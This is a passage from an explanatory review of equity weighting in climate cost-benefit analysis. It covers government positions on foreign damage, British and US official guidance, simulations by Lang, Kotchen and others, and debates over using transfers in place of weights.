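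The same thing happens with other gases. In *Equity is more important for the social cost of methane*, Errickson, Keller and colleagues (2021) estimate the damage from a tonne of methane at $933 without weights. With weights, the central estimate is $8,290 for the United States and $134 for sub-Saharan Africa. Both weighted figures describe the same worldwide harm, wherever the methane is emitted. The African figure is lower because a much smaller loss reduces well-being by the same amount when it falls on people with African incomes. An equity-weighted figure is therefore incomplete without its reference income, which can change the number sixtyfold.

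Weights designed for use within one country don't reflect income differences between countries. Ferranna and colleagues calculate weights for low-, middle- and high-income countries, using each group's own median income as the reference. The poorest fifth gets a similar weight in all three groups, because incomes are about as spread out in rich countries as in poor ones. In the three-country example, everyone has their own country's reference income, so using national references would make every weight one and the total would be $309 billion, the same as the unweighted sum. Ferranna and colleagues therefore advise analysts of global policies to put all the weights on a common scale.

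### The ethical case for weighting across countries

Azar and Sterner make the basic argument for equity weights in *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (2017, a reprint of a 1996 article). Economists commonly add gains and losses across countries and generations as if a dollar were worth the same to everyone, but it isn't. Stanton later relied on the same point to object that Negishi weights set aside diminishing marginal utility between regions but not between generations.

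Azar and Sterner assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost 1.5% of income in both rich and poor countries, that η = 1, and that future well-being matters as much as present well-being. They estimated the damage at $260–590 per tonne of carbon, or about $70–160 per tonne of carbon dioxide, depending on whether they looked 300 or 1,000 years ahead. That was 50–100 times the estimate from DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy as a single region. They attributed almost all of the difference to the discount rate, the weight on losses in poor countries and a better model of how long carbon stays in the air.

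How much weighting adds to the total depends on the reference income. If everyone in the three-country example lost 1.5% of income, the plain sum and the weighted total at world average income would both be $333 billion. The weighted total is larger only with a higher reference income; at A's income it is $1,350 billion. With equal percentage losses and η = 1, then, the larger total is the amount that richer people would have to give up to suffer an equal loss of welfare, which matters if richer people are going to pay. It is not evidence that the harm is worse than the plain sum suggests.

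A year after that article first appeared, the economists Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and David Pearce set out a general formula, which Anthoff and Tol reproduce. It multiplies each country's damage by the marginal utility of its people's income and by the marginal social value of their well-being, then divides by a constant that converts the result into money. The formula covers the whole family of social welfare functions: a utilitarian sets the social value of everyone's well-being to one, while a prioritarian sets it higher for the worse off. It is better than adjusting people's valuations directly because it leaves each person's estimated WTP unchanged and keeps the ethical judgment separate, where a critic can change it.

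Fankhauser and co-authors set the constant to what marginal utility would be if everyone shared the world's income equally. A dollar would then add the same well-being whoever had it, so no actual group's dollars would set the standard. Anthoff and Tol explain that this choice reflects a worry that a reference taken from today's unequal world might lead governments to use emission cuts to correct injustices unrelated to climate change.

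The choice of constant probably can't prevent this. The constant cancels when costs and benefits have the same weights, and a dollar in C counts 20 times as much as a dollar in A whatever the reference. Projects that benefit C at A's expense will still look attractive because C is poor, even if climate change did not make it poor. Someone who thinks climate policy should ignore existing poverty has to object to the weights themselves.

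### What a national government should count

The derivation assumes a planner who cares equally about everyone in the world, but governments answer to their own citizens. In a 2007 paper, published in a journal in 2010, Anthoff and Tol criticised the British government and the European Commission for using equity-weighted global estimates of climate damage in analyses of domestic policy.

Anthoff and Tol identify an inconsistency that a government would face even if it cared about foreigners. Suppose A's government uses weights with world average income as the reference, but only for climate policy. An illness that one of its citizens would pay $600 to avoid counts as $148 when a heatwave causes it, and as $600 when local air pollution does. The government would spend about four times as much to prevent the illness caused by air pollution, although the citizen is equally sick. They conclude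 that a government that adopts equity weights has to use them for every decision.

They propose four positions that avoid valuing domestic harm inconsistently, and estimate the SCC for each in 16 regions. The table gives four of the regions, in dollars per tonne of carbon, at η = 1 and with a discount for impatience of 1% a year:

| Position | United States | Western Europe | China | Sub-Saharan Africa |
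|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty: ignore damage abroad | 0.91 | 1.54 | 7.49 | 0.57 |
| Altruism: count foreigners' well-being at a tenth | 13.35 | 11.56 | 8.59 | 0.92 |
| Compensation: pay foreigners for the damage | 33.76 | 32.35 | 12.70 | 18.85 |
| Good neighbour: count foreigners' well-being in full | 125.27 | 101.76 | 18.49 | 4.02 |

For comparison, the plain sum over all regions is $15.56, and the equity-weighted total at world average income is $27.86. The estimates are old and come from one model, FUND, so the differences between positions matter more than the levels.

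Sovereignty is the simplest position to defend if a government's only duty is to its voters. It also gives the lowest figure in every region, which illustrates the free-rider problem.

The altruistic government cares about foreigners as much as its citizens do. One-tenth is an illustrative figure, and a government could try to estimate the true weight from what its people give to poor countries. But this makes the value of an African farmer's losses depend on how generous Americans feel, which seems the wrong basis for deciding what people who cause harm owe those who suffer it.

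A good neighbour government responds to that objection by counting a welfare loss abroad in full if its own emissions caused it. It uses its own citizens' income as the reference, so domestic damage keeps its ordinary dollar value and the inconsistency over the two illnesses disappears. For a tonne of its own emissions, the result is the same as under complete altruism. But a complete altruist would also have to send large sums to relieve poverty that their country did not cause, whereas a good neighbour can hold that harming people is worse than failing to help them. That distinction lets a government use equity weights for climate damage without applying them to its whole foreign budget, and it is probably the best answer to the charge that anyone who weights one thing must weight everything. It does not excuse a government from weighting gains and losses among its own rich and poor citizens.

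If every government were a good neighbour, carbon prices would range from $4 in sub-Saharan Africa to more than $100 in the richest regions. A global utilitarian planner who could not move money between regions would choose the same pattern, because cutting the last tonne would then reduce well-being by the same amount in every region. This pattern is inefficient because the world would spend more than necessary for the same reduction in emissions.

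Compensation counts foreign losses at their plain dollar value, because people who are fully compensated lose no well-being. The American figure is still more than twice the plain sum, because American taxpayers would bear the future cost. Their incomes grow more slowly than those of most victims, so the model discounts the payments less. Compensation also burdens poor emitters, who would have to pay richer victims what the victims' losses are worth to them. Sub-Saharan Africa's figure is therefore $19, almost five times its good-neighbour figure.

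Anthoff and Tol apply the good-neighbour rule only where compensation is impossible. If Americans could reliably pay the people they harm, paying would be better for both sides than spending $125 to prevent damage that $34 would make good. Anthoff and Tol do not choose among the four positions. They think reasonable people will disagree about them and that settling such disagreements is politicians' job.

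### Weights in official guidance

Several European governments have used equity weights for climate damage. Del Campo and colleagues list Britain's first official SCC, from 2002, and the German Environment Agency's 2019 estimate. Since 2009, Britain has based its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emission targets instead of the SCC, which avoids having to judge how to add up damage across countries.

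Distributional weights, the more general name for equity weights, have lasted longer in Britain's domestic guidance. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, includes utilitarian weights. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumes η = 1 but cites studies that put it at 1.3 and 1.5. Those values would give someone with a quarter of the reference income weights of 4, 6.1 and 8.

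*The Green Book 2026* (Webster, 2026) describes the updates that followed the Treasury's 2025 review of the Green Book. In its *New Green Book* statement announcing the change, HM Treasury said that ministers must not use benefit-cost ratios as a crude pass/fail test. This is close to Nyborg's proposal that analysts present the total as one piece of information among several.

For a short time, the United States went further than Britain. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing them. The new version allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by (median American income / own income)^1.4. A household with half the median income got a weight of 2.6, and one with twice the median got 0.38. Rennels and Errickson explain in *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*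 that weights were optional, but an agency using them had to apply them to all benefits and costs. It could present the weighted result as its main analysis or alongside an unweighted one. Requiring agencies to weight costs as well as benefits prevented the mismatch that made the $600 billion project look worthwhile.

The revised circular also took a global view of benefits, so an agency could weight losses abroad on the same American scale. If A were the United States and its $60,000 were the median, a dollar lost in C would count as $66, and the shared harm would be about $3,200 billion, more than ten times the unweighted sum. Rennels and Errickson find that the weights would multiply the actual American SCC by nearly eight.

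Critics objected to the weights even for domestic use. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that they assume identical utility functions for everyone and could cause substantial inefficiency when agencies protect property. Suppose two flood barriers cost the same, but one would save $10 million of property for households with twice the median income and the other would save $4 million for median households. The weights reduce the $10 million to $3.8 million, so the agency would build the second barrier and $6 million more property would be lost. A supporter would answer that losing the $4 million would hurt the median households slightly more than losing the $10 million would hurt the richer ones. The critics can reply with the Kaldor-Hicks argument that the richer households could have compensated the others, although no agency would arrange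 the payment.

A more practical complaint is that agencies lack the data. Ferranna and colleagues note that analysts have rarely studied how a policy's costs fall on different income groups, and weights are no use without that information. A report from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) argues that weighting is still feasible for many federal agencies and nonprofit organisations, and possibly for some state and local ones.

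American agencies had little time to use equity weights under the revised Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new rules applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024 and to other final regulations from 1 January 2025, and OMB rescinded them in February 2025. President Trump's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) had ordered this in January and restored the circular's 2003 version. In April, the OMB director's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) rescinded the guidance on federal spending, which had included the same weights, and reinstated the 1992 version.

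The return to unweighted dollars means that cost-benefit analysis gives tax and welfare rules no credit for redistributing income. When a rule moves $1 billion from median households to households with half the median income, the gain and loss cancel out, and any administrative cost makes the total negative. With the 2023 weights, the same transfer would have produced a net gain of about $1.6 billion. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the required analysis ignores the goals that motivate such rules. They want the government to exempt tax and transfer rules from it.

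The restored rules also change whose losses enter the main total for global harms. Under the 2003 circular, agencies are to focus on benefits and costs to American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). If Country A followed the same instructions, it would count $60 billion of the shared harm in its main analysis and report the other $249 billion separately, with no adjustment for the poverty of the people who bear it.

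## How far the choice of weights changes the estimates

Published estimates of how much the weights matter range from about a tenth to a factor of more than 25. Most of that spread arises because researchers variously apply the weights to damages, a price that everybody pays, votes, or attitudes to the future, and it has little to do with ethics.

### Damage in American dollars

The largest effects come from weighting damage alone. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Science* how the optional weights in the 2023 American guidance would have changed the SCC. They used GIVE, which estimates damage country by country and is one of the three models behind the $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in December 2023. GIVE's unweighted estimate is $185. The researchers weighted each country's damage using the guidance's η of 1.4 and American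 income as the reference, so a country with a third of American income gets a weight of nearly 5.

In this kind of model, η affects discounting and attitudes to risk as well as the weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, Prest and colleagues compared pairs of calculations that differed only in whether they included the weights. The weights multiply the SCC by about 4 at η = 1, nearly 8 at η = 1.4, about 10 at η = 1.5 and more than 25 at η = 2.

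The discount rate on future well-being hardly affects the multiple, but it does affect the SCC itself. The weighted SCC is about $400 per tonne of carbon dioxide at a rate of 1.5% a year and more than $1,300 at 0.1%.

When η changes all three at once, the SCC first falls, because discounting has the larger effect, and then rises as the weights on poor countries come to outweigh it. Anthoff and Tol's worldwide estimates, by contrast, fell steadily as η rose from 0.5 to 1.5, but they stated those estimates in dollars at world average income. American income is about 4.5 times as high in their data. Restated at American income, the estimates for η = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are roughly $153, $126 and $124 per tonne of carbon, so there is almost no fall between η = 1 and 1.5.

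Most of the eightfold increase also comes from the choice of reference income. The median American income is above the 90th percentile of the world distribution, so more than 90% of the world's people get a weight above one. If the reference were a quarter as high, roughly the ratio of the world average to Country A in the three-country example, every weight would be one-seventh as large and the increase would be only 10% to 15%.

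Prest and colleagues expect that weighting by income group within countries, instead of by national average income, would raise their estimates further. They also point out that the decision whether to count harm to foreigners can change the social cost of carbon by an order of magnitude. A government's choice between giving foreign losses a weight of zero or one therefore matters about as much as its choice between one and more than one.

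### One price that everyone pays

A weighted SCC leaves out the people who pay for cutting emissions. Lang includes them by looking for the carbon price that would produce the most well-being if every country charged it and no money moved between countries.

The terms that gave each country's preferred uniform price also give this price. When the price P rises by a dollar, country i pays P × sᵢ for its extra cuts and avoids damage of dᵢ × S. Let wᵢ be the equity weight of its people. The best price is the one at which the weighted costs equal the weighted gains:

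P = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ(sᵢ/S)

The best uniform price is the equity-weighted SCC divided by the average weight of the people who make the cuts. In the three-country example at η = 1, with Country A's income as the reference, the weights are 1, 4 and 20. The equity-weighted SCC is $324, which is 4.7 times the plain sum of $69.60. But that average weight is 4.05, so the best uniform price is $80, only 15% above the plain sum. A different reference income would change the equity-weighted SCC and the average weight by the same factor, so the price would still be $80.

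Lang proves when this price exceeds the plain sum of damages, which is the price that Negishi weights produce. With a rich North and a poor South, it does so exactly when

d_S / d_N > s_S / s_N

Giving more weight to the poor raises the uniform price only if the South's damage relative to the North's is greater than its emission cuts relative to the North's. Lang also proves that this condition holds exactly when the South prefers a higher uniform price than the North.

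Lang's proposition about votes follows from the same formula. If we replace dᵢ with Pᵢ × (sᵢ/S), where Pᵢ is country i's preferred price, the best price becomes an average of the countries' preferred prices, with country i weighted by wᵢ × sᵢ. Lang assumes that a country's cuts are proportional to its total income, nᵢyᵢ, and that its equity weight is proportional to 1/yᵢ^η, so its weight in the average is proportional to nᵢ × yᵢ^(1 − η). Negishi weights count every dollar equally, as if η were 0 here, so a country's weight in the average is proportional to its total income ("one dollar, one vote"). At η = 1, income per person cancels and the weight is proportional to population ("one person, one vote").

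At other values of η, welfare maximisation no longer resembles equal voting. With η = 1.5, the value used in Lang's simulations, the preference of someone in C counts 4.5 times as much as that of someone in A, because the ratio is the square root of the twentyfold income gap. With η = 0.5, the ratio is reversed.

### When weighting the poor lowers the price

Suppose the three countries' losses were reversed, so that people in A would give up 2% of their income to avoid the harm and people in C only 1%. Their preferred prices would swap, to $100 in A and $50 in C, and the plain sum would be $80. The price that maximises well-being at η = 1 would be lower, at $70, because people in C would gain less from a high price than it cost them, and the weights would magnify their loss.

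The same can happen when the poor are equally vulnerable but make more of the cuts. Many poorer economies rely on coal and old equipment, so a given price can produce large cuts there. Lang illustrates both cases with a South that has 3.7 times the North's population and a North that has 3.2 times the South's income per head. If damage and cuts are both proportional to income, the weights do not change the price. If the South loses half as large a share of its income as the North, the welfare-maximising price is 17% below the plain sum at η = 1 and 23% below it at η = 1.5. If the shares lost are equal but a given price makes the South cut twice as much relative to its income, the welfare-maximising price is 14% below the plain sum at η = 1 and 18% below it at η = 1.5.

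Population growth matters too, because people pay for the cuts now and most of the damage comes later. In Lang's two-period version, the South's population grows by 2% a year for fifty years while the North's stays constant. Even if both regions lose the same share of income, the welfare-maximising price is 22% above the plain-sum price at η = 1, because more people in the South will suffer the damage than pay for the cuts.

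Fast income growth in the South has the opposite effect when η is above 1, because it makes future victims less poor. At η = 1.5, the same population growth raises the price by 29% if incomes in both regions grow by 2% a year, but by only 16% if incomes in the South grow by 4%.

### What Lang's simulations find

Which of these cases describes the real world is an empirical question. Lang uses the 2010 version of RICE, Nordhaus's regional model, which has twelve regions, and rules out transfers between them. The table gives the best carbon price in 2025, in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, at two discount rates for impatience, the lower from Nicholas Stern and the higher from Nordhaus.

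| | Discount of 1.5% | Discount of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights, one price | $25 | $100 |
| Equal welfare weights, one price | $29 | $121 |
| Equal welfare weights, prices may differ: United States | $338 | over $410 |
| Equal welfare weights, prices may differ: China | $32 | $134 |
| Equal welfare weights, prices may differ: Africa | $5 | $23 |

If every region must charge the same price, equal welfare weights raise it by about 15% at the higher discount rate and 21% at the lower one. They also reduce industrial emissions over the whole simulation, which runs to 2595, by 5% and 13% respectively. Lowering the discount rate has a far larger effect on the price, quadrupling it whatever the weights.

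The 15% depends almost entirely on Africa. When Lang repeated the calculation with Africa's weight set to zero, the carbon price followed nearly the same path as with Negishi weights. Giving Africa the same damage from warming as the United States brought peak warming back to 3.00°C, the level with Negishi weights. Africa matters this much because, in the model, it loses the largest share of its income, its population grows fastest, and it cuts emissions relatively little when the carbon price rises.

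The regions' preferred prices for 2025 show why poor regions other than Africa make little difference. The preferred price is $64 for Africa and $29 for India, but $13 for China and $7 for the countries Lang groups as Eurasia. It is $63 for the European Union and $30 for the United States. Giving more weight to people in China lowers the global price, which offsets part of the increase from giving more weight to people in Africa. The global result is therefore only as reliable as one model's estimate of African damage, and Lang recommends repeating the exercise with other models and with data on inequality within regions.

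Lang's version of the plain sum uses Negishi weights that change over time, and Anthoff and colleagues showed that such weights distort regions' patience. Some of the 15% could reflect that distortion, but probably only a small part, because removing Africa made the two price paths almost coincide.

When carbon prices may differ between regions, the same welfare weights produce much larger changes. Each region's best price is then the equity-weighted SCC with that region's own income as the reference. The American price is 13.5 times the uniform price of $25, and the African price is a fifth of the uniform price. Emissions are 21% lower than in the Negishi solution (27% at the lower discount rate), and peak warming falls from 3.00°C to 2.60°C. Most regions charge more than $25, and their extra cuts outweigh the extra emissions of the three poorest regions.

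Under this policy, the four poorest regions are better off in every period. The rich regions lose overall, although all regions consume more after 2150 because there is less warming. In practice, production could move to countries with low carbon prices. Lang thinks charges on imports and binding emission targets could prevent this, but the simulation does not test them.

Lang's theory does not guarantee that differing prices reduce world emissions. They do so when

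(u′_S × d_S) / (u′_N × d_N) > s_S / s_N

where u′ is marginal utility. The South's damage now counts in units of well-being, so a large income gap makes the condition easier to meet. It could still fail if the South suffered little damage and could cut emissions very easily. The extra cuts in the North would then be smaller than the cuts that the South no longer made.

### Votes among fifteen regions

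*Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2016) simulates the votes that Weitzman had imagined, using Nordhaus's data for fifteen countries and regions. It sets the true worldwide SCC at $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus had divided the damage among the regions by averaging three climate models. The European Union bears nearly 14% of it, the United States about 11% ($4.24 of the $40), and South Africa less than 1%. Each region also has its own cost of cutting emissions.

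The preferred prices run from $13 in Eurasia to $91 in India, and about half of the regions prefer a price above $40. A region's preferred price is the worldwide damage multiplied by the region's share of the damage and divided by its share of the cuts. India's share of the damage must therefore be about 2.3 times its share of the cuts, and Eurasia's must be about a third of its share of the cuts.

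| Rule | Price chosen | Average preferred price with the same votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per country or region | $45 | $44.80 |
| Votes by population | $51 | $54.60 |
| Votes by GDP | $46 | $45.30 |
| Unanimity | $21 | |

If each region has one vote, Brazil is the median voter. The unanimous price is the highest that no region would reject in favour of having no agreement, and Eurasia determines it. Eurasia would accept a little more than its preferred $13, because it gains when others cut. It would reject $26, twice its preferred price, because other regions would still make some cuts for their own benefit without an agreement.

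Requiring unanimity therefore lowers the price much more than switching among the three majority rules does. Those rules all give prices above $40. The prices are within $6 of each other, partly because Nordhaus's regional damages are roughly proportional to GDP. Kotchen also tried the actual voting shares in three parts of the World Bank, which gave $46, $48 and $54. The Bank was then using $30 a tonne.

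The GDP-weighted average of preferred prices is $45.30, while the plain sum of damages is $40. Lang's proposition equates the two, but its assumption about cuts does not hold here. China, for example, makes 26% of the world's cuts when countries move from no cooperation to the efficient price, a large share relative to its income. That move would leave China, Eurasia and South Africa worse off than without any agreement, even though the world as a whole would gain.

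All these numbers are from the 2016 working paper. The journal version, Kotchen's *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2018), renames the "strategic" SCC the "preferred" SCC and keeps the main conclusion, that a country's preferred SCC exceeds the damage to that country alone but may be above or below total worldwide damage.

The simulations also differ on which countries would push for a high price. India's preferred price is more than twice the SCC in Kotchen's simulation but only slightly above the plain-sum price in Lang's. Regional damages are evidently too uncertain for much confidence in any one country's preferred price. This uncertainty affects the result of a vote less than it affects predictions of which countries would be pleased with that result.

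### Attitudes to the future

Dong and colleagues weighted survey answers about money and risk rather than climate, so their data are further removed from damage. Respondents said how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later, and chose between payments now and payments in a year. They also answered similar questions about taking risks.

These answers give scores, not discount rates. To convert them, Dong and colleagues used a separate survey of about 200 economists, who had stated the values they considered right for public policy. They stretched the two scales until the 5th and 95th percentiles matched. Each respondent then has a rate of impatience ρ and a value of η, and the usual formula gives a discount rate:

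discount rate = ρ + η × growth rate of consumption

The conversion assumes that someone who is impatient about a payment next year would be impatient about the climate in 2100. The authors say they cannot test this. Their comparisons are mixed. The national SCCs they calculate tend to be higher where governments charge more for carbon, but slightly lower where more people say they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change.

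Discounting explains why the average SCC of $30.50 per tonne of carbon is so far above the median of about $7. Suppose three people discount $100 of damage a hundred years from now at 1%, 4% and 7% a year. Today they would value it at $37, $2 and 11 cents. The median is $2, but the average is $13, nearly all of it due to the most patient person. Using the average rate of 4% for everyone would also give $2. Dong and colleagues use the term "Weitzman premium" for the gap between an average of SCCs and the SCC for average attitudes, after Weitzman's earlier work on uncertain discount rates.

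The survey results follow the same pattern on a larger scale. About one in twenty respondents does not discount the future at all. Impatient people also tend to have high values of η, which spreads discount rates further apart. The most common SCC is about $1, and a patient minority largely determines the average.

The weights matter less than the method of averaging:

| Weighting (dollars per tonne of carbon) | SCC for average attitudes | Average of SCCs |
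|---|---|---|
| People equally | $5.40 | $30.50 |
| Countries equally | $6.70 | $34.00 |
| By GDP | $7.50 | $43.10 |
| Equity weights | $10.30 | $55.40 |

Moving down either column less than doubles the figure, while moving across raises it more than fivefold. All the figures are low, since $30.50 per tonne of carbon is only about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Dong and colleagues assume that people become less vulnerable as they grow richer, and their average respondent is less patient than Western economists.

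The premium also depends on other assumptions. It multiplies the SCC by 2.7 under one set and by 195 under another, in which mild warming brings early benefits and later warming brings losses, so a person's patience determines whether they see mostly benefits or mostly losses. Weighting countries by population when converting the survey scores lowers the average SCC from $30.50 to $26.10 and the SCC for average attitudes from $5.40 to $1.80.

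The usual reason for equity weights does not cover opinions, but Lang's result offers another possible justification for the equity-weighted row, since maximising welfare implies weights on preferred prices. However, those weights are proportional to nᵢ × yᵢ^(1 − η), so a person's weight is inversely proportional to income only at η = 2, and everyone has equal weight at η = 1. Lang's result also concerns prices that differ because countries face different damages and costs, whereas Dong and colleagues give every respondent the same worldwide damage.

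The row also seems to leave out population. Dong and colleagues describe the weight on each country's average as world income per head divided by the country's income per head, with no term for population. A small poor country would then count as much as a large one with the same income per head. In the three-country example, the preferred prices are $50, $75 and $100. Multiplying each price by its country's income ratio and taking a simple average gives $193, which is more than any country's preferred price. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of countries corrects this and gives $94, and including population as well gives $91.

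It is unclear whether the $55.40 has been inflated in this way, but there is reason to suspect it. The authors attribute the figure to people in poor countries such as Botswana and Ghana, whose attitudes they say imply a high SCC. Yet *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, which they published a year earlier, found a substantially higher SCC in the rich global north than in the south. If so, weights that favor poor countries should lower the average, but here they produce the highest figure in both columns. If the weights do not sum to one, $55.40 is not an average of people's opinions.

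The 2024 paper used the same survey but gave everyone in a country that country's average attitudes. The average over countries was $15.40 per tonne of carbon. The average over people was lower, at $12.20, because people in populous countries tend to be more impatient. The medians were about $10 for countries and $4 for people. The average for the 181 economists whose views the paper used for the conversion was $34.80. The paper concluded that published estimates were unrepresentative and too high.

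A year later they wrote that they were reversing that result, because keeping the differences between people within a country, instead of using a national average, restores the influence of the patient minority. In both papers, counting people gives a lower figure than counting countries. The papers differ on whether the world's population would support more or less climate policy than experts recommend, almost entirely because one averages attitudes and the other averages the consequences of those attitudes.

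### A harm that comes quickly

Climate change is an unusual test because so much of the damage lies far in the future. Ferranna's *The Global Burden of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, 2024) compares benefit-cost analysis with social welfare analysis for a harm that struck within months. When losses come quickly, η hardly affects discounting and works almost entirely through the weights, so raising it cannot shrink the total much by making future victims count for less.

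If a pandemic cost everyone in the three-country example 5% of a year's income, the unweighted loss would total $1,110 billion. With world average income as the reference, weights at η = 1 leave this total unchanged, as they do for any equal percentage loss. Weights at η = 1.5 raise it to about $1,430 billion.

But a disease that mainly kills older people might do more harm in rich countries, where populations are older. If A lost 10% of its income, B 5% and C 2%, the plain sum would be $1,374 billion and the weighted total at η = 1 would be $1,006 billion. Weighting would lower the estimated loss by 27%, for the same reason that it can lower a carbon price. Real pandemics also cause deaths, and when these are counted, the weighted total depends heavily on the value the analyst places on a death in a poor country.

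### Why some differences are small and others very large

Counting every dollar equally provides a common starting point for the climate studies:

| Study | What the weights act on | Change from counting dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Lang, prices may differ | Worldwide damage, in American dollars | 13.5 times as high |
| Prest and colleagues | Worldwide damage, in American dollars | Nearly 8 times as high |
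| Lang, one price | Damage and the cost of cuts | 15% higher |
| Kotchen | Votes by population | 11% higher |
| Dong and colleagues | Average of SCCs over people | 29% lower |
| Dong and colleagues | Equity-weighted average of SCCs | 29% higher |

The very large changes occur when the unit is a rich person's dollar and costs are unweighted. The full income gap then affects the estimate, and a higher η magnifies its effect. The American and African prices in Lang's simulation imply that consumption per head is about 17 times as high in the United States as in Africa. A dollar in Africa therefore counts as $17 at η = 1, nearly $70 at η = 1.5 and almost $300 at η = 2. Weighting the costs as well cancels most of this effect, because poor people pay for some of the cuts under a uniform price.

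A weighted average of preferred prices must lie between the lowest and highest of those prices. In Kotchen's data the range is $13 to $91, and realistic weights move the average across only part of it. Weighted damages have no such limits, because their weights need not sum to one.

Reweighting can change an average only if the quantity being averaged varies with income. For a uniform carbon price, the size of the effect depends on how much more vulnerable poor countries are and what share of emissions cuts they make. Lang's and Kotchen's data differ on both. In surveys of attitudes, the effect depends on how patience varies with income, which is why its sign can differ from row to row.

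Equity weights greatly change the target of a government that plans to pay for emissions cuts with its own rich taxpayers' money. If negotiators must agree on one price for every country, the weights change that price by perhaps a fifth, which is less than a modest disagreement about the discount rate would change it. The same model with the same ethics can produce both results, because the cost falls on different people in each case.

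## Who pays, and whether transfers can settle fairness separately

Many economists prefer cost-benefit analysis that ignores who pays. They advise governments to choose the policy with the largest dollar gain and then help poorer people through taxes and transfers, because this wastes less than designing every policy to favour the poor. Kaufman calls this the "CBA Story". Critics reply that the transfers require a government with the power to tax the gainers and pay the losers, and no such government exists for the whole world.

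### Why domestic economists leave redistribution to taxes

Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, has developed the domestic argument in the most detail. Suppose a city could spend $10 million on a clinic in a poor district whose residents would be willing to pay $6 million for it. An agency that uses equity weights might approve the clinic. But cutting the residents' taxes by $6 million instead would leave them just as well off and save the city $4 million.

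One objection is that a tax cut for the poor discourages work, because families lose it when they earn more. Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered in 1994 that helping the poor through other rules discourages work too. If families lose access to the clinic when they earn more, the clinic discourages work as much as the tax cut does, and it also wastes $4 million. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has added that taxes are better targeted. A tax office knows each household's income, while a clinic helps whoever lives nearby.

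Kaplow applies the same reasoning to public goods. The government raises each income group's taxes by exactly what the good is worth to that group. Nobody is better or worse off at any income, so incentives to work don't change, and any money left over is a gain. If A, B and C were income groups in one country and the project cost $300 billion, taxes of $600, $225 and $60 a head would raise $309 billion, and the government could return the extra $9 billion as $6 per person. If the project cost $320 billion, the same taxes would fall $11 billion short, and no tax schedule could leave everyone better off. The plain dollar sum therefore identifies the projects that can benefit everyone once taxes adjust, provided that people with the same income value the good equally and that its value to them doesn't depend on how much they work.

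This is more specific than the Kaldor-Hicks test because it describes a tax change that a government could make. But the government still has to make it. If it doesn't, a common fallback argument is that gains and losses will even out over many policies. Acland and Greenberg (2023) reject this argument in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*. Suppose one policy raises the income of a person in A by 1% and lowers that of a person in C by 0.5%. The gain is $600 and the loss is $15, so the policy passes. A second policy raises the income of the person in C by 1% and lowers that of the person in A by 0.5%. The gain is $30 and the loss is $300, so it fails. At η = 1, the two policies are equally good for total well-being. A government that decides by the dollar total would adopt the first kind every time, and the compensation it owes the poor would keep growing.

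### What survives between countries

Kenneth Arrow and co-authors, quoted by Kaufman, wrote in 1995 that a modern analysis should ask "whether compensation is likely to occur", not only whether it could. Some defenders of the domestic argument agree that it applies only within a country. Cass Sunstein, a former White House regulatory chief, points out that governments don't make poor people buy expensive cars with high safety ratings, because that isn't a sensible way to help them. But in the same article he denies that an international agency should protect a rich person before a poor one just because the rich person would pay $100 to avoid a risk and the poor person $1.

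Actual transfers are small. According to the OECD, its main donor countries gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income. That is less than half the 0.7% target the United Nations adopted in 1970. At the donors' 0.33% rate, Country A would give about $20 billion a year. It would have to give $4,520 billion, three-quarters of its income, to bring everyone in the three-country example to the average income, where a dollar would be worth the same to all of them.

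Compensating people for one policy takes much less than that. When everyone pays in proportion to income, the $320 billion project gives B and C 58 cents for each dollar A loses. Cash would do better if more than 58 cents of each dollar reached them. Some aid is spent in the donor country on administration or housing refugees, and officials may steal some of the rest. Even with large losses, cash can do more good than a badly chosen project. At η = 1, sending a dollar from A to C raises total well-being as long as more than five cents reach C.

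The harder question is whether cash transfers are a real alternative. Weisbach and Eric Posner argued in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice* that a climate treaty should leave every country better off, and that rich countries should fight poverty by more direct means. A defender of this view can add that if rich countries refuse to send aid, they have no more reason to accept the same loss through a high carbon price. This is a fair objection to using equity weights to get around political resistance. But voters may believe they must not harm foreigners without believing they must support them, which is the distinction behind Anthoff and Tol's good-neighbour rule. They may also prefer spending on their own power stations to sending money abroad.

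Kaplow's scheme works best where countries can pool the cost of a public good. If the project were a global system for detecting new viruses, the three countries could split the $300 billion bill roughly in proportion to what the system is worth to each, and none would need to send aid to another. The scheme is harder to apply to carbon because the cuts happen in particular places. Unless somebody pays them, the people of a poor country bear the cost of closing their own coal plants.

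### When the efficient amount depends on who is rich

The advice to choose the efficient policy first and share out the money afterwards assumes that the same policy is efficient however the money is shared. For a public good, the efficient policy generally changes with the distribution of money, as Bergstrom's example of a two-person household illustrates. Shiell (2003) raises this problem for climate agreements in *Equity and efficiency in international markets for pollution permits*.

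The plain dollar sum in the three-country example is $309 billion, so a $320 billion project fails. Suppose A first gives C $1,100 billion, or 18% of A's income, and people in each country would still pay the same share of their income for the project. A's total falls from $60 billion to $49 billion, C's rises from $24 billion to $46 billion, and the sum rises to exactly $320 billion. Any larger transfer makes the project efficient. A government that planned to make such a transfer would be wrong to reject the project beforehand as inefficient.

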